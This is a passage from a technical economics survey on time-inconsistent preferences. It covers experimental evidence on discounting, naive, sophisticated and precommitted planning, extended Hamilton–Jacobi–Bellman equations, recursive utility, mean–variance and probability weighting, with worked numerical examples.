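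By this measure, 43% of the participants were inconsistent, but only 24% violated both time-consistency and stationarity. For nearly half of that 24%, the two violations went in opposite directions, which hyperbolic discounting cannot explain. Participants who violated only time-consistency had less access to informal credit and lost more wealth between the rounds. This supports Halevy's explanation that shortages of cash change people's choices.

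Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024), in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, question whether one week is long enough to reveal a preference for the present. Halevy's largest reward for waiting, 10% a week, also compounds to more than 14,000% a year. They instead offered 413 Danish adults annual interest rates of 5% to 50% over delays of two weeks to a year, and tested 182 of them again the next year. They estimated a discount function for the whole population, allowing for random error in people's choices and for differences between those who took part and those who did not.

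In the first round the multiplier β on future dates was 1.002, so discounting was almost exactly exponential. Yet the estimated annual discount rate fell from 10.9% to 7.5% between the rounds, and Harrison and colleagues rejected both time-invariance and time-consistency. In the first round, someone with these average rates who counts kroner at face value would have preferred 1,000 kroner in two years to 1,090 in three. A year later she would have preferred the 1,090. Her discount function passed Strotz's test in the first round, and she changed her mind because she became more patient.

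Other studies report different results. Harrison and colleagues describe a study of low-to-moderate earners in Boston whose discounting was stable over time but not exponential, which implies time-inconsistency. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, finds that the same person's discounting varies systematically across repeated measurements.

The results also depend on what people choose between. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, ran a three-day online experiment in which participants chose how many typing tasks to do. Participants took on 14% more work when choosing for a future day than when choosing for the same day. Estimates of β for effort were between 0.70 and 0.79, while β for money did not differ significantly from 1. Halevy's share of time-consistent students may therefore be too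 high for decisions about work.

### Revisions after news

Experiments in which people choose twice have their own weakness, because people may learn something between the two choices that changes their preference. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only about 20% did so when the snack arrived. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show that time-consistent people could behave this way. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of feeling too full for an unhealthy snack, in which case she prefers the healthy one by 5 units of utility. Otherwise she prefers the unhealthy one by 1 unit. In advance, the healthy snack is better by 0.2 units on average, so she chooses it. On the day, she has an 80% chance of switching to the unhealthy one.

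She would not have to revise a plan that covered both cases, but the experiment lets her name only one snack in advance. Strack and Taubinsky prove that under fairly general conditions, revisions can rule out time-consistent expected utility only if people reverse an earlier ranking with certainty. Otherwise the estimate of β depends on what the researcher assumes people learned. In one of their examples, a worker plans to split a task equally between two days and on the first day does 45% of it on average. The same data give values of β from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on the assumptions.

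This problem affects any experiment in which participants' circumstances may change, including the experiments in Canada, Nigeria and Denmark. A student who runs short of cash in week 4 may take the immediate $100 even though her preferences are consistent. Strack and Taubinsky show that researchers can measure inconsistency if the choices involve something whose value to the person does not change with such news, such as money paid far in the future.

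## Choosing a plan when the discount function fails the test

An agent whose relative weights on future dates change as those dates approach can respond in three ways. A precommitted agent chooses her best plan now and binds herself to it. A naive agent chooses the plan that looks best at each date and does not foresee that she will revise it. A sophisticated agent chooses the best plan that she predicts her later selves will follow. *Me, myself and I* (Hernández and Possamaï, 2021) traces all three to Strotz.

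In the three-date example, with wealth of 1, utility 2√c and a weight of ½ on every future date, the precommitted agent consumes 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the naive agent ends up consuming 2/3, 4/15 and 1/15. The sophisticated agent works backwards. She knows that at date 1 she will consume four-fifths of whatever wealth w she has left, because date 1 will then have twice the weight of date 2. Seen from date 0, leaving w is therefore worth

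½ × 2√(4w/5) + ½ × 2√(w/5) = 1.342√w.

Wealth w left for later would be worth 1.414√w to her if she could make her later self split it equally. Since she can't, she chooses c₀ to maximise 2√c₀ + 1.342√(1 − c₀), which gives c₀ = 20/29. The table shows how each self values the three outcomes.

| Agent | Consumption | Value at date 0 | Value at date 1 of what remains | Value at date 2 of what remains |
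|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2.4495 | 1.2247 | 0.8165 |
| Naive | 2/3, 4/15, 1/15 | 2.4076 | 1.2910 | 0.5164 |
| Sophisticated | 20/29, 36/145, 9/145 | 2.4083 | 1.2457 | 0.4983 |

A sophisticated agent values commitment much more than foresight. At date 0 she would give up 1/30 of her wealth to bind her later self, whereas foresight makes her better off than the naive agent by the equivalent of only 0.06% of her wealth. Foresight also makes her spend more at the start, because she expects her later self to divide any savings badly, and date 2 ends up with the least.

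Precommitment gives the best result by her date-0 weights, but she needs a way to bind herself to it. Karnam, Ma and Zhang (2016), in *Dynamic Approaches for Some Time Inconsistent Problems*, point to contracts between an employer and an agent, where the employer usually cannot change the terms once the contract begins. Without a way to bind herself, she has to rely on resolve to keep to the plan when she would rather do something else. Jia, Liang and Luo (2026), in *Equilibria for Time-inconsistent Regular-singular Control Problems with Non-exponential Discount*, reject this as a description of how people behave.

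Under naive choice, the agent does not know that her preferences will change. At each date she does what is best by her current weights, but she wrongly predicts her own behaviour, and others can exploit this. Suppose she holds claims to 4/15 at date 1 and 1/15 at date 2. At date 0 she will pay a small fee to swap them for 1/6 at each date, and at date 1 she will pay another to swap back. A sophisticated agent would foresee the second trade and refuse the first.

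Sophisticated choice produces a plan that she never wants to revise, given what her later selves will do, and it requires no binding device. But she has to predict those selves correctly, and there can be another plan that every self prefers. In the table, her date-1 and date-2 selves would both have been better off if her date-0 self had been naive.

### When foresight makes no difference

Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that naive and sophisticated agents with logarithmic utility consume the same amounts. Suppose the agent's date-0 weights are 1, D(1) and D(2), and that her later self will consume a share s of the remaining wealth w at date 1. At date 0, the utility she expects from dates 1 and 2 is

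D(1) ln(sw) + D(2) ln((1 − s)w) = [D(1) + D(2)] ln w + a term that depends only on s.

Her choice at date 0 affects w but not s, so a bad split lowers her utility by the same amount however much she saves. She therefore consumes 1/(1 + D(1) + D(2)) of her wealth at date 0, whether or not she foresees the split. With weights of 1, ½ and ½, an agent of either kind consumes 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of her initial wealth at dates 0, 1 and 2, while the precommitted agent consumes 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

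With other utility functions, the way the agent's later self splits the remaining wealth affects how much an extra dollar of savings is worth. For 2√c, a bad split makes the dollar worth less, so the sophisticated agent saves less than the naive one. With relative risk aversion R = 3, the dollar is worth more when the later self wastes some of the wealth, so the sophisticated agent saves more. She consumes 38.3% of her wealth at date 0, against 38.6% for the naive agent.

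Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, show that naive and sophisticated agents also agree for some utilities that are not logarithmic. Suppose the agent's utility is f₁(g(c₀)c₁, g(c₀)c₂) at date 0 and f₂(g(c₀)c₁, g(c₀)c₂) at date 1, with the same function g in both. Her consumption at date 0 then does not depend on later prices or on the form of f₁ or f₂. Whether naive or sophisticated, she makes the same choices as someone who uses the date 1 utility at both dates. Selden and Wei call her effectively consistent. In a market she is safe from the kind of trades described above. The paper also gives tests of whether a set of prices and purchases could have come from such an agent.

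With logarithmic utility, the unchanging preferences that lead to the plan 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 have weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3. These weights are neither exponential nor quasi-hyperbolic, and they give the next date more weight than the 1/2 she gives it.

### Strotz's rule and Pollak's correction

Strotz recommended that someone who cannot precommit choose "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". He also proposed a way to find this plan when time is continuous. Each self controls only an instant, so he reasoned that only the discount rate at that instant should matter. He concluded that the agent should replace her discount function with an exponential one that falls at her initial discount rate.

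Pollak showed that this does not give the best plan that she will actually follow. Each self controls only an instant, but she has to decide how much wealth to leave to later selves, and that decision depends on the weight she gives to every later date.

Suppose the agent gives utility t years away a weight of

D(t) = ½e^(−0.02t) + ½e^(−0.18t).

Her discount rate is 10% a year at first and falls towards 2% for distant dates. If she has logarithmic utility and no final date, she would consume 10% of her wealth a year under Strotz's rule. But leaving 1% more wealth raises the logarithm of consumption by 0.01 at every later date, whatever share of wealth her later selves consume. Her discount weights over all future dates add up to 27.8 years, so she does best to consume 1/27.8 of her wealth, or 3.6%, a year. The naive agent consumes the same share, as Pollak's result for logarithmic utility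 implies.

### Deviating for a vanishing interval

In discrete time, a plan is an equilibrium if no self would gain by changing her own choice while all later selves keep to theirs. In continuous time this requirement rules out no plan, because a self who consumes more for a single instant spends no extra wealth and leaves every self's utility unchanged.

*Investment and Consumption without Commitment* attributes the solution to Ivar Ekeland and Ali Lazrak, who let each self act together with her immediate successors for a short time and then let that time shrink to zero. Björk, Khapko and Murgoci (2016), in *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time*, state the definition for a general problem. Let J be the value of a plan to the self at time t. Let û be the proposed plan, and let uₕ be a plan that departs from it from t until t + h and then returns to it. The proposed plan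 is an equilibrium if, for every such departure from every time and wealth,

lim inf [J(û) − J(uₕ)]/h ≥ 0 as h tends to zero.

The lower limit covers cases where the ratio does not converge. The gain from any short departure tends to zero, so the test divides by h to measure the gain per unit of time.

A departure of length h whose gain is proportional to h² still passes, because the gain per unit of time vanishes as h shrinks. Björk and colleagues acknowledge that a limit of zero may therefore mark a point that is not a maximum. Hernández and Possamaï tighten the definition by requiring that, for any tolerance ε, there is a length of time such that no shorter departure gains more than ε per unit of time. The same length must work for all dates and departures. Other researchers require that short departures gain nothing.

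The kinds of departure the definition allows also matter. Jia and colleagues study a firm that chooses its effort continuously and can pay dividends in lumps. They construct a plan that the firm would never leave if it could change only its effort or only its dividends, but would leave if it could change both at once.

Later selves may also react to a departure in different ways. If each self follows a rule that depends on her wealth, a self who spends more today changes what later selves spend, but if later actions are fixed in advance, they do not respond. He and Zhou note that the two kinds of equilibrium can differ greatly. They also describe another definition, which divides time into short periods, gives each self full control of one period, and takes the limit as the periods shrink. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) reports that this definition agrees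 with the one based on short departures for equilibria in which consumption is proportional to wealth.

### Deriving the extended equation

Let the agent's wealth X follow the stock market of Merton's problem, with excess return μ, volatility σ and no interest on cash. She gets utility u(c) from consuming at the rate c and utility u(X_T) from her wealth at a final date T. If every self follows an equilibrium rule with consumption ĉₛ at time s, the value of wealth x to the self at time t is

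V(t, x) = Eₜ[∫ₜᵀ D(s − t)u(ĉₛ) ds + D(T − t)u(X_T)].

Suppose the self at t consumes at the rate c and holds a fraction f of her wealth in stock for a short time h, and that the rule applies again afterwards. She receives about u(c)h in that time. The self at t + h values the rest at V(t + h, Xₜ₊ₕ), but she uses the weights D(s − t − h), while the self at t uses D(s − t). For small h the later self's weight is higher by −D′(s − t)h, where D′ is the slope of the discount function. The self at t therefore values the rest at about V(t + h, Xₜ₊ₕ) − hG, where

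G(t, x) = Eₜ[∫ₜᵀ −D′(s − t)u(ĉₛ) ds − D′(T − t)u(X_T)].

G is the rate at which the value of an unchanged plan shifts simply because its dates come closer. In an equilibrium, no choice of c and f gives the self at t more than V(t, x) to first order in h, and the rule itself gives exactly that. Applying Itô's formula to V, dividing by h and letting h go to zero gives

Vₜ + max [u(c) + (fμx − c)Vₓ + ½f²σ²x²Vₓₓ] = G,

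where the maximum runs over c and f. This is the extended Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for non-exponential discounting. The right-hand side depends on consumption at every later date, which follows from the maximum on the left. The agent therefore has to solve for V together with the expected utilities that make up G. Under the equilibrium rule, the expected utility of consumption at any given future date is a martingale, which supplies the remaining equations.

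If D(t) = e^(−δt), then −D′ = δD, so G = δV and the equation is the usual one with discount rate δ. *Investment and Consumption without Commitment* (2007) notes the same for its version of the equation. If the agent receives utility only at the final date, D(T − t) multiplies every expected utility, and the terms with D′ cancel. Her best holdings are then the same as if she did not discount, as in the earlier result for an investor who cares about a single date.

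For logarithmic utility, Björk and colleagues solve the system exactly. The value function has the form a(t) ln x + d(t), and the agent consumes a share 1/a(t) of her wealth per year. Their equation for a gives

a(t) = ∫ D(s) ds + D(T − t),

where the integral runs from zero to T − t. This is the total weight she gives to the present and all later dates. With the discount function above, she consumes 13.6% of her wealth a year when ten years remain. The discount function has no effect on the fraction of her wealth that she holds in stock, which is still μ/σ².

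Björk and colleagues derive their general system informally, then prove that any smooth enough solution gives an equilibrium. *A regular equilibrium solves the extended HJB system* (Lindensjö, 2019) proves the converse for equilibria whose control and associated expected values are smooth enough, so finding such an equilibrium plan is equivalent to solving the system.

### The martingale condition with a shifting criterion

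Hernández and Possamaï prove an extended form of Bellman's principle directly from their definition of equilibrium, without assuming that V is smooth. It also covers markets that depend on their whole past. For the consumption problem above, it states that for any later time τ, including a random one such as the moment when wealth first reaches a given level,

V(t, Xₜ) = max Eₜ[V(τ, X_τ) + ∫ (u(cₛ) − Gₛ) ds],

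where the integral runs from t to τ and Gₛ is the value of G at time s and the wealth reached by then. The equilibrium plan attains the maximum.

The equilibrium condition has the same form as the supermartingale and martingale conditions. The value of the remaining wealth, plus the utility received so far, minus the accumulated shift G, is a supermartingale under every admissible plan and a martingale under the equilibrium plan. G is calculated assuming that later selves follow the equilibrium rule from whatever wealth the agent has reached, even if she got there by departing from that rule.

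The three-date example shows why the subtraction is necessary. The sophisticated agent's value at date 0 is 2.4083. By date 1 she has received utility of 1.6609 and values the rest of her plan at 1.2457, for a total of 2.9066. The total has risen, although she has learned nothing and has followed her plan, because the weight on date 1 has gone from ½ to 1. This adds 0.4983, half the utility of consuming 36/145. Subtracting it brings the total back to 2.4083, and the same calculation at date 2 also gives 2.4083. If she had consumed 2/3 at date 0, as the naive agent does, the total at date 1 after the subtraction would have fallen to 2.4076.

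With exponential discounting, the shift is δV, and subtracting it amounts to discounting. The total is then a martingale exactly when utility received so far plus the value of the remaining wealth, all discounted to date 0, is a martingale. Dybvig used this condition for a consumer.

The principle requires the criterion to change smoothly with the date at which the agent evaluates a plan. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, prove a version for criteria that change with the agent's circumstances, such as a target that moves with her wealth. Circumstances change at random, so the shift has to account for how the criterion and wealth vary together. They recover non-exponential discounting as a special case by treating time as one of the circumstances.

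### The time-consistent twin

If we treat u(c) − G as the agent's utility, the extended principle becomes an ordinary Bellman principle. Björk and colleagues conclude that for every time-inconsistent problem in their framework that has an equilibrium, there is a time-consistent problem with the same best plan and value as the equilibrium. Hernández and Possamaï derive the same result from their principle. Both groups note that the time-consistent problem is of little practical use for finding a plan, because its utility contains G, and calculating G requires the equilibrium.

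In the three-date example, the twin does not discount. She gets 2√c at each date but loses utility when she carries wealth forward. Carrying w from date 0 to date 1 loses her 0.894√w, and carrying it from date 1 to date 2 loses her √w. Her best plan is 20/29, 36/145 and 9/145, with a value of 2.4083, and she never wants to change it. Another consistent agent, who loses nothing by carrying wealth forward but gives dates 0, 1 and 2 calendar weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.3, has the same best plan.

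So an agent who never revises her plan may still have time-inconsistent preferences, and we cannot infer her discount function from what she spends in one market. More evidence may distinguish the three agents. The sophisticated agent would pay up to 3.3% of her wealth for a device that binds her to her date-0 plan, while the two consistent agents would pay nothing. A change in the interest rate can also help. If cash doubled in value each period, the sophisticated agent would consume 43% of her wealth at date 0, and the agent with calendar weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.3 would consume 48%. This second test fails with logarithmic utility, because the agent with weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 then spends exactly as the sophisticated agent does at every interest rate.

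Mbodji (2026), in *Time consistent portfolio strategies for a general utility function*, finds an equivalent problem that is easier to interpret. Under some conditions on the utility function, the equilibrium plan in Merton's market is optimal for an agent with a different discount rate. This rate averages the original rates over future dates, weighted by how much an extra dollar now would add to discounted utility at each date. It generally depends on wealth and time. It also depends on the plan, so Mbodji starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the rate stops changing.

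For the discount function that falls from 10% to 2%, with no final date, the rate is constant if relative risk aversion is constant. It is 3.6% for logarithmic utility, equal to the share of wealth consumed. For R = 3, it is 2.9% if the agent can trade the stock from Merton's problem and 2.4% if she can hold only cash. An economist who estimated 2.9% from her spending with the stock and used that rate to predict her spending without it would overestimate her consumption.

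### Several equilibria, or none

An agent may have more than one equilibrium plan. Suppose she can save at every date, forever. Saving lowers her utility by 1 unit at that date and raises it by 1.5 units at the next. She weights present utility by 1 and utility n periods away by ½ × 0.9ⁿ. If she expects never to save again, saving now changes her discounted utility by −1 + 0.45 × 1.5 = −0.325, so never saving is an equilibrium.

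Now suppose each self saves as long as every earlier self has saved, and nobody saves once any self has failed to. Saving now and at every later date is worth 1.25 to her, and not saving is worth nothing, so she saves. After a failure, no self gains by starting again on her own. This plan is also an equilibrium, and every self prefers it to never saving. It is no longer an equilibrium if there is a final date, because the last self will not save whatever earlier selves did, so the self before her has no reason to save either, and so on back to the start.

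Hernández and Possamaï report that Nicolas Vieille and Jörgen Weibull found that problems with an endless horizon and non-exponential discounting usually have several equilibria with different payoffs. The value function is then only the value of a particular equilibrium. For stopping problems, Yu-Jui Huang and Zhou Zhou looked for an equilibrium at least as good as every other from every starting point. In the saving example no equilibrium is best for every self, and the theory gives no rule for choosing among them. In one equilibrium the first self does not save, and every later self saves as long as all the selves since the first have saved. This plan is worth 1.575 to the first self, compared with 1.25 if she also saves, but the second self loses the 1.5 units that the first self's saving would have brought her.

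An equilibrium may also fail to exist. Suppose someone owes $200 and pays an $80 late fee the next morning for each day she waits. She counts every dollar equally and gives all future dates a weight of ½. To today's self, paying today costs $200, paying tomorrow $140, in two days $180 and in three days $220. If every self paid at once, today's self would wait a day. If every self waited, the fees would never end, so today's self would pay. No rule that treats all days alike is therefore an equilibrium, unless she can choose at random. Paying on every third day is an equilibrium, because a self who skips her turn has to wait three days, which costs $220 instead of $200. But there are three such rules, depending on which day the count starts. Hernández and Possamaï mention an example by Ken Seng Tan, Wei Wei and Xun Yu Zhou in which no stopping plan is an equilibrium.

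In 2016, Björk and colleagues left open whether the extended equations have a solution and whether it is unique, and wrote that they had no idea how to proceed. Hernández and Possamaï prove existence and uniqueness for problems in which the agent's choices do not affect volatility. Their result covers someone who chooses only how much to consume, but not someone who also chooses how much stock to hold.

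*Equilibrium under Time-Inconsistency* (2026) proves that an equilibrium exists for a class of problems in which the criterion depends on the date of evaluation, as it does with non-exponential discounting. The proof first lets the agent choose at random and gives her a small reward for randomness, measured by entropy. The reward smooths her choices, so the equations have a smooth solution. As the reward shrinks to zero, the solutions converge to an equilibrium of the original problem. The proof therefore does not need the original equations to have a smooth solution, and whether they do is still an open question in general.

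### Changing the later criteria

Karnam and colleagues keep the date-0 plan and change how the agent judges it later. They look for a time-consistent sequence of criteria, one for each date, that starts with today's, and call it a dynamic utility. The date-0 value is then the same as in the original problem, 2.4495 in the three-date example. They object that an equilibrium does not solve the original problem, because its date-0 value is generally different (2.4083 in the example).

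A discount function is easy to repair, because the agent only has to treat her date-0 weights as calendar weights, which in the example give dates 1 and 2 equal weight. In other problems the new criterion is harder to find. If an investor trades off the mean of her wealth against its variance, the weight she puts on variance has to change with her wealth. Karnam and colleagues construct this weight from the best plan, and they acknowledge that needing the plan in advance is unsatisfactory. In a linear case they find a dynamic utility without using the plan, but they leave the general problem open. They want to cover problems where no best plan exists, because the best attainable value at date 0 is still well defined in those problems.

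Dynamic utility resembles forward utility in that both derive later criteria from today's. A forward utility measures the wealth an investor has accumulated by a later date, whereas a dynamic utility measures what she can still do between that date and the final date.

The repair can be written down for any agent who has a best plan, so it cannot show that she will follow that plan. At date 1 the agent in the example still prefers 4/15 and 1/15 to 1/6 and 1/6. Judging herself by the equal weights would take as much resolve as keeping to a precommitted plan without a binding device. The repair suits someone who can set the later criterion for another person. For example, a client can write a fund manager's objective for each year at the outset and then let the manager choose freely at every date, and the manager will carry out the client's original plan.

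## Testing recursive utility, mean–variance and probability weighting

Discounted expected utility adds up an agent's utility across dates and averages it across cases. Other preferences combine dates and cases differently, but Cohen and Elliott's test also applies to them. It requires that if two plans agree until tomorrow, and one will be worth at least as much as the other tomorrow in every case, then that plan is worth at least as much today.

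### Recursive utility

An agent has recursive utility if her value today is an increasing function of her consumption today and of the certainty equivalent of her value tomorrow. Tjalling Koopmans introduced such preferences for choices without risk in 1960, and David Kreps and Evan Porteus extended them to risky choices in 1978. In the form that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin made standard in 1989, the value at date n is

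Vₙ = (cₙ^b + δmₙ^b)^(1/b), with mₙ = (Eₙ[Vₙ₊₁^(1−R)])^(1/(1−R)).

Here m is the certainty equivalent, R is relative risk aversion, and b determines how readily the agent moves consumption between dates. Her elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − b), is the percentage by which she shifts consumption towards a date when consumption at that date becomes 1% cheaper. Discounted expected utility is the special case b = 1 − R, where R determines both her attitude to risk and her willingness to move consumption between dates. Recursive utility passes Cohen and Elliott's test because raising tomorrow's value in every case raises m, which raises today's value.

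Suppose an agent with $100 consumes at three dates and invests in the double-or-halve market between dates. She doesn't discount, and b = ½. Because R = 1, m is the geometric mean of the next date's values. Working backwards, she finds that wealth w is worth w at the last date, 2.061w one date earlier and 3.186w at the start. She consumes $31.39 at the start and puts half of the rest in stock, the same share as any investor with R = 1.

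Her value plus the utility received so far is not a martingale, because she does not add utilities. The right total follows from the recursion. If she consumes c when her wealth is worth v, then tomorrow's value must have a certainty equivalent of (√v − √c)² for the recursion to hold. No plan can do better than this, and the best plan reaches it. Taking logarithms gives

E₀[ln V₁] ≤ ln V₀ − F, with F = −2 ln(1 − √(c₀/V₀)).

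So the logarithm of her value, plus the accumulated F, is a supermartingale under every plan and a martingale under the best one. Under the best plan, it starts at 5.764 and moves to 6.110 after a rise or 5.417 after a fall, which average 5.764. If she consumed $50 at the start, the average would be 5.703. If she consumed the optimal amount but held only stock, the average would be 5.705. This is a drop of 0.0589, the same as for an investor with logarithmic utility.

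Recursive utility is time-consistent, but it makes the agent care about when she learns things. Suppose she will consume 1 unit at date 1 and, depending on a coin toss, 4 units or 1 unit at date 2. If the coin lands at date 1, her value at that date is 9 or 4, with a certainty equivalent of 6. If it lands at date 2, the certainty equivalent of the toss is 2 and her value at date 1 is (1 + √2)² ≈ 5.83. She prefers the early toss even though she can't act on the result. An agent with discounted expected utility would be indifferent between the two.

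### Other ways to separate risk from time

Recursive utility is one of several ways to let an agent dislike risk more or less than she dislikes uneven consumption. Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman proposed another, in which she maximises the expectation of a concave function of her total utility from the present onwards. De Gennaro Aquino, Desmettre and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium control theory for Kihlstrom–Mirman preferences in continuous time*, compare this with recursive utility and with a third approach, in which she takes a certainty equivalent for each date separately and then adds across dates. Of the three, only recursive utility is time-consistent.

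Kihlstrom and Mirman's version fails because past utility drops out of the total. Suppose the concave function is the logarithm. The agent receives 10 units of utility today, and tomorrow she can have either 4 units for certain or a coin toss for 9 or 1. Today she compares a total of 14 with a toss between 19 and 11, whose certainty equivalent is 14.46, and plans to take the toss. Tomorrow she no longer counts the 10 units, so the toss between 9 and 1 has a certainty equivalent of 3, and she takes the 4 instead.

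A recursive form does not guarantee consistency either, if its terms depend on the date of evaluation. Wang, Yong and Zhou (2022), in *Optimal Controls for Forward-Backward Stochastic Differential Equations*, give an example without risk, discounting or any final payoff. At each moment s, an agent who takes action u incurs a cost of u + u² minus the sum of all her actions from s until the end. An action at s therefore lowers her cost at every moment from the start t to s, and her best action is (s − t − 1)/2. When she reconsiders at a later time τ, the reductions before τ no longer count, and her best action becomes (s − τ − 1)/2. The same difficulty can arise whenever a cost depends on a forward-looking quantity, such as the price of an option.

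### Recursive utility built forward

The standard recursive problem requires the agent to choose her aggregator (the function that combines consumption with future value), her final date and her model of the market at the outset. Zakaria Bensaid, Anis Matoussi and Thaleia Zariphopoulou let her update all three in *Forward recursive aggregator systems and the forward Epstein-Zin recursive paradigm*. They look for a random utility U and an aggregator F for which the total

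U(t, Xₜ) + ∫ F(s, cₛ, U(s, Xₛ), Zₛ) ds,

with the integral running from 0 to t, is a local supermartingale under every admissible plan that keeps the integral finite, and a local martingale under at least one. Z is the volatility of her utility along the wealth process. It appears because a recursive agent may dislike uncertainty about her future utility in itself. In the usual case F contains a penalty proportional to Z². An increasing concave rescaling of utility then removes the penalty without changing the best plans, just as the logarithm did in the three-date example.

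After the rescaling, she can choose her portfolio and her consumption separately. With one stock, a market price of risk λ and a utility volatility a, her utility must satisfy

dU = [(λUₓ + aₓ)²/(2Uₓₓ) − B] dt + a dW,

where B is the largest value of F(t, c, U) − cUₓ over all consumption rates c. Without B this is the equation for forward utilities of wealth alone. The best holding of stock has the same formula, and the modeller again chooses the volatility a.

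The price test changes, however. For a forward utility that adds up utility over time, marginal utility along the optimal wealth process is a pricing kernel. Here F depends on U, which gives marginal utility an extra drift, so Bensaid and colleagues have to multiply marginal utility by a discount factor to recover a kernel.

They solve the Epstein–Zin case explicitly. Utility is Lₜx^(1−R)/(1−R), the form of Nutz's opportunity process, and the aggregator includes a rate of impatience that may change with the news. Take the stock from Merton's problem, R = 3 and a constant impatience of 3% a year. If L is constant, the share of wealth consumed per year is

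3% × η + 1.5% × (1 − η),

where η is the elasticity of substitution and 1.5% is the best certainty-equivalent growth rate. With η = ⅓ this is the 2% of the ordinary Merton problem. With η = 2 it is 4.5%. She holds half her wealth in stock in both cases.

The starting level of L is part of her utility today and determines the share of wealth she consumes now. Suppose η = ⅓ and her starting utility implies a share of 2.5% instead of 2%. The equation for L then makes the share rise until it becomes infinite after about 80 years, so she has the utility of someone whose money must last exactly that long. If the share starts at 1.5%, it falls towards zero.

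### Mean–variance

Many investors judge a portfolio by the mean of its final value minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose an investor has $100 and two periods in the double-or-halve market, and uses the mean minus 0.005 times the variance. The variance of final wealth W has two parts:

Var₀[W] = E₀[Var₁[W]] + Var₀[E₁[W]].

The first part is the average of the variance that will remain tomorrow, and the second is the variance of tomorrow's conditional mean. Her value today is therefore the expected value of tomorrow's criterion, less 0.005 times the variance of tomorrow's conditional mean. Tomorrow the conditional mean will be known, so the second part will be zero.

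When she plans today, she can reduce that second part by taking less risk after a rise, when her expected wealth is already high, and more after a fall. Her best plan is to hold $49.4 of stock at first, then $29.6 after a rise or $59.3 after a fall. Tomorrow she gains nothing from this balancing. Holding h dollars of stock for one period adds h/4 to her expected wealth and 0.5625h² to its variance, so she wants to hold $44.4 after either a rise or a fall, whatever her wealth.

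| Agent | Stock at first | After a rise | After a fall | Mean | Variance | Value at date 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | $49.4 | $29.6 | $59.3 | 123.46 | 2,346 | 111.73 |
| Naive | $49.4 | $44.4 | $44.4 | 123.46 | 2,483 | 111.04 |
| Sophisticated | $44.4 | $44.4 | $44.4 | 122.22 | 2,222 | 111.11 |

The revision violates Cohen and Elliott's condition. At date 1 it raises the naive agent's criterion by 0.62 in both cases, from 154.32 to 154.94 after a rise and from 80.25 to 80.86 after a fall. At date 0 it lowers the criterion by 0.69, because she ends up with the mean she planned but a higher variance. Since the criterion is in dollars, a sophisticated agent would pay up to 62 cents to commit to the original plan.

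Björk and colleagues trace the failure of Bellman's principle under mean–variance preferences to the square of expected final wealth in the variance. The law of iterated expectations does not apply to nonlinear functions of expected values, such as this square. They also list a criterion that depends on the agent's present wealth as a possible cause, which would apply here if the weight on variance varied with wealth.

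The precommitted plan is also the best plan for an expected-utility investor with utility −(223.46 − x)², who never revises it. The target of $223.46 is the planned mean plus $100. The mean–variance investor instead resets her target when her expected wealth changes, to $260.49 after a rise and $186.42 after a fall. To keep to the plan while still using a mean–variance criterion, she would have to raise her weight on variance to 0.0075 after a rise and lower it to 0.00375 after a fall. Karnam and colleagues proposed changing the weights in this way.

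### Probability weighting

John Quiggin developed rank-dependent utility in 1982. It replaces the probability p of doing at least as well as a given outcome with a weight w(p). Economists have used it to explain why people buy lottery tickets and why many own no stocks.

Suppose an agent counts every dollar equally and uses w(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p for probabilities between 0 and 1, so that the best and worst outcomes each receive an extra weight of 0.1. She owns a ticket that pays $100 if a stock rises twice, where each rise has probability ½. After one rise, she can exchange the ticket for $55. At date 0, keeping the ticket is worth w(¼) × 100 = $30 and exchanging it after a rise is worth w(½) × 55 = $27.50, so she plans to keep it. After the rise, the ticket is worth only w(½) × 100 = $50, so she takes the $55.

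The conflict arises because she weights the probability of the whole sequence. At date 0 she gives two rises a weight of 0.3, but weighting each rise separately gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. *Dynamic Portfolio Selection and Asset Pricing Under Neo-Additive Probability Weighting* studies investors with weights of this form. An investor who can commit plans to sell after losses, which leaves her with a chance of a large gain. According to *Consistent investment of sophisticated rank‐dependent utility agents in continuous time*, sophisticated agents who trade continuously can aim for the same kind of final wealth as in Merton's model, with the market price of risk rescaled by a function of time.

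He, Strub and Zariphopoulou (2021), in *Forward rank‐dependent performance criteria*, ask whether a forward utility can exist under such weights. Because neither Bellman's principle nor the notion of a martingale carries over to these weights, they give the investor a utility function for every date and a separate weighting function for every pair of dates s and t. Under every strategy, the value at s of wealth at t, computed with the weighting function for s and t, must be at most the utility of wealth at s, and under some strategy the two must be equal. They prove that this condition is equivalent to requiring time-consistent plans whose value stays the same over time.

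If utilities, weights and market coefficients are not random, only two possibilities remain. In one, the investor's weights are so pessimistic that she never holds stock. This happens exactly when, for every p, the weight w(p) she gives to the cheapest cases with total probability p is at most the market price of a dollar paid in those cases. With a market price of risk of 0.3, for example, a dollar paid a year from now in the cheapest half of cases costs 38 cents, so her weight on that half is at most 0.38.

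In the other, the weights must have the form

w(p) = N(N⁻¹(p) + (κ − 1)√(Aₜ − Aₛ)),

where N is the cumulative normal distribution, A is the clock that accumulates the squared market price of risk, and κ is a positive number that she chooses. She is optimistic if κ is above 1 and pessimistic if it is below 1. With κ = 1.5 and the stock from Merton's problem, she treats an even chance as 56% over one year and as 62% over four.

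This form works because adding a constant to N⁻¹(p) shifts a normal distribution. For any wealth that rises with the stock, the weights are then the probabilities of a market with a different mean return, where the law of iterated expectations holds. The shift must grow with the length of the interval in this way for the weights over different intervals to be consistent. He and colleagues show that if the weights did not depend on the starting date, the investor would have to use the true probabilities or hold no stock.

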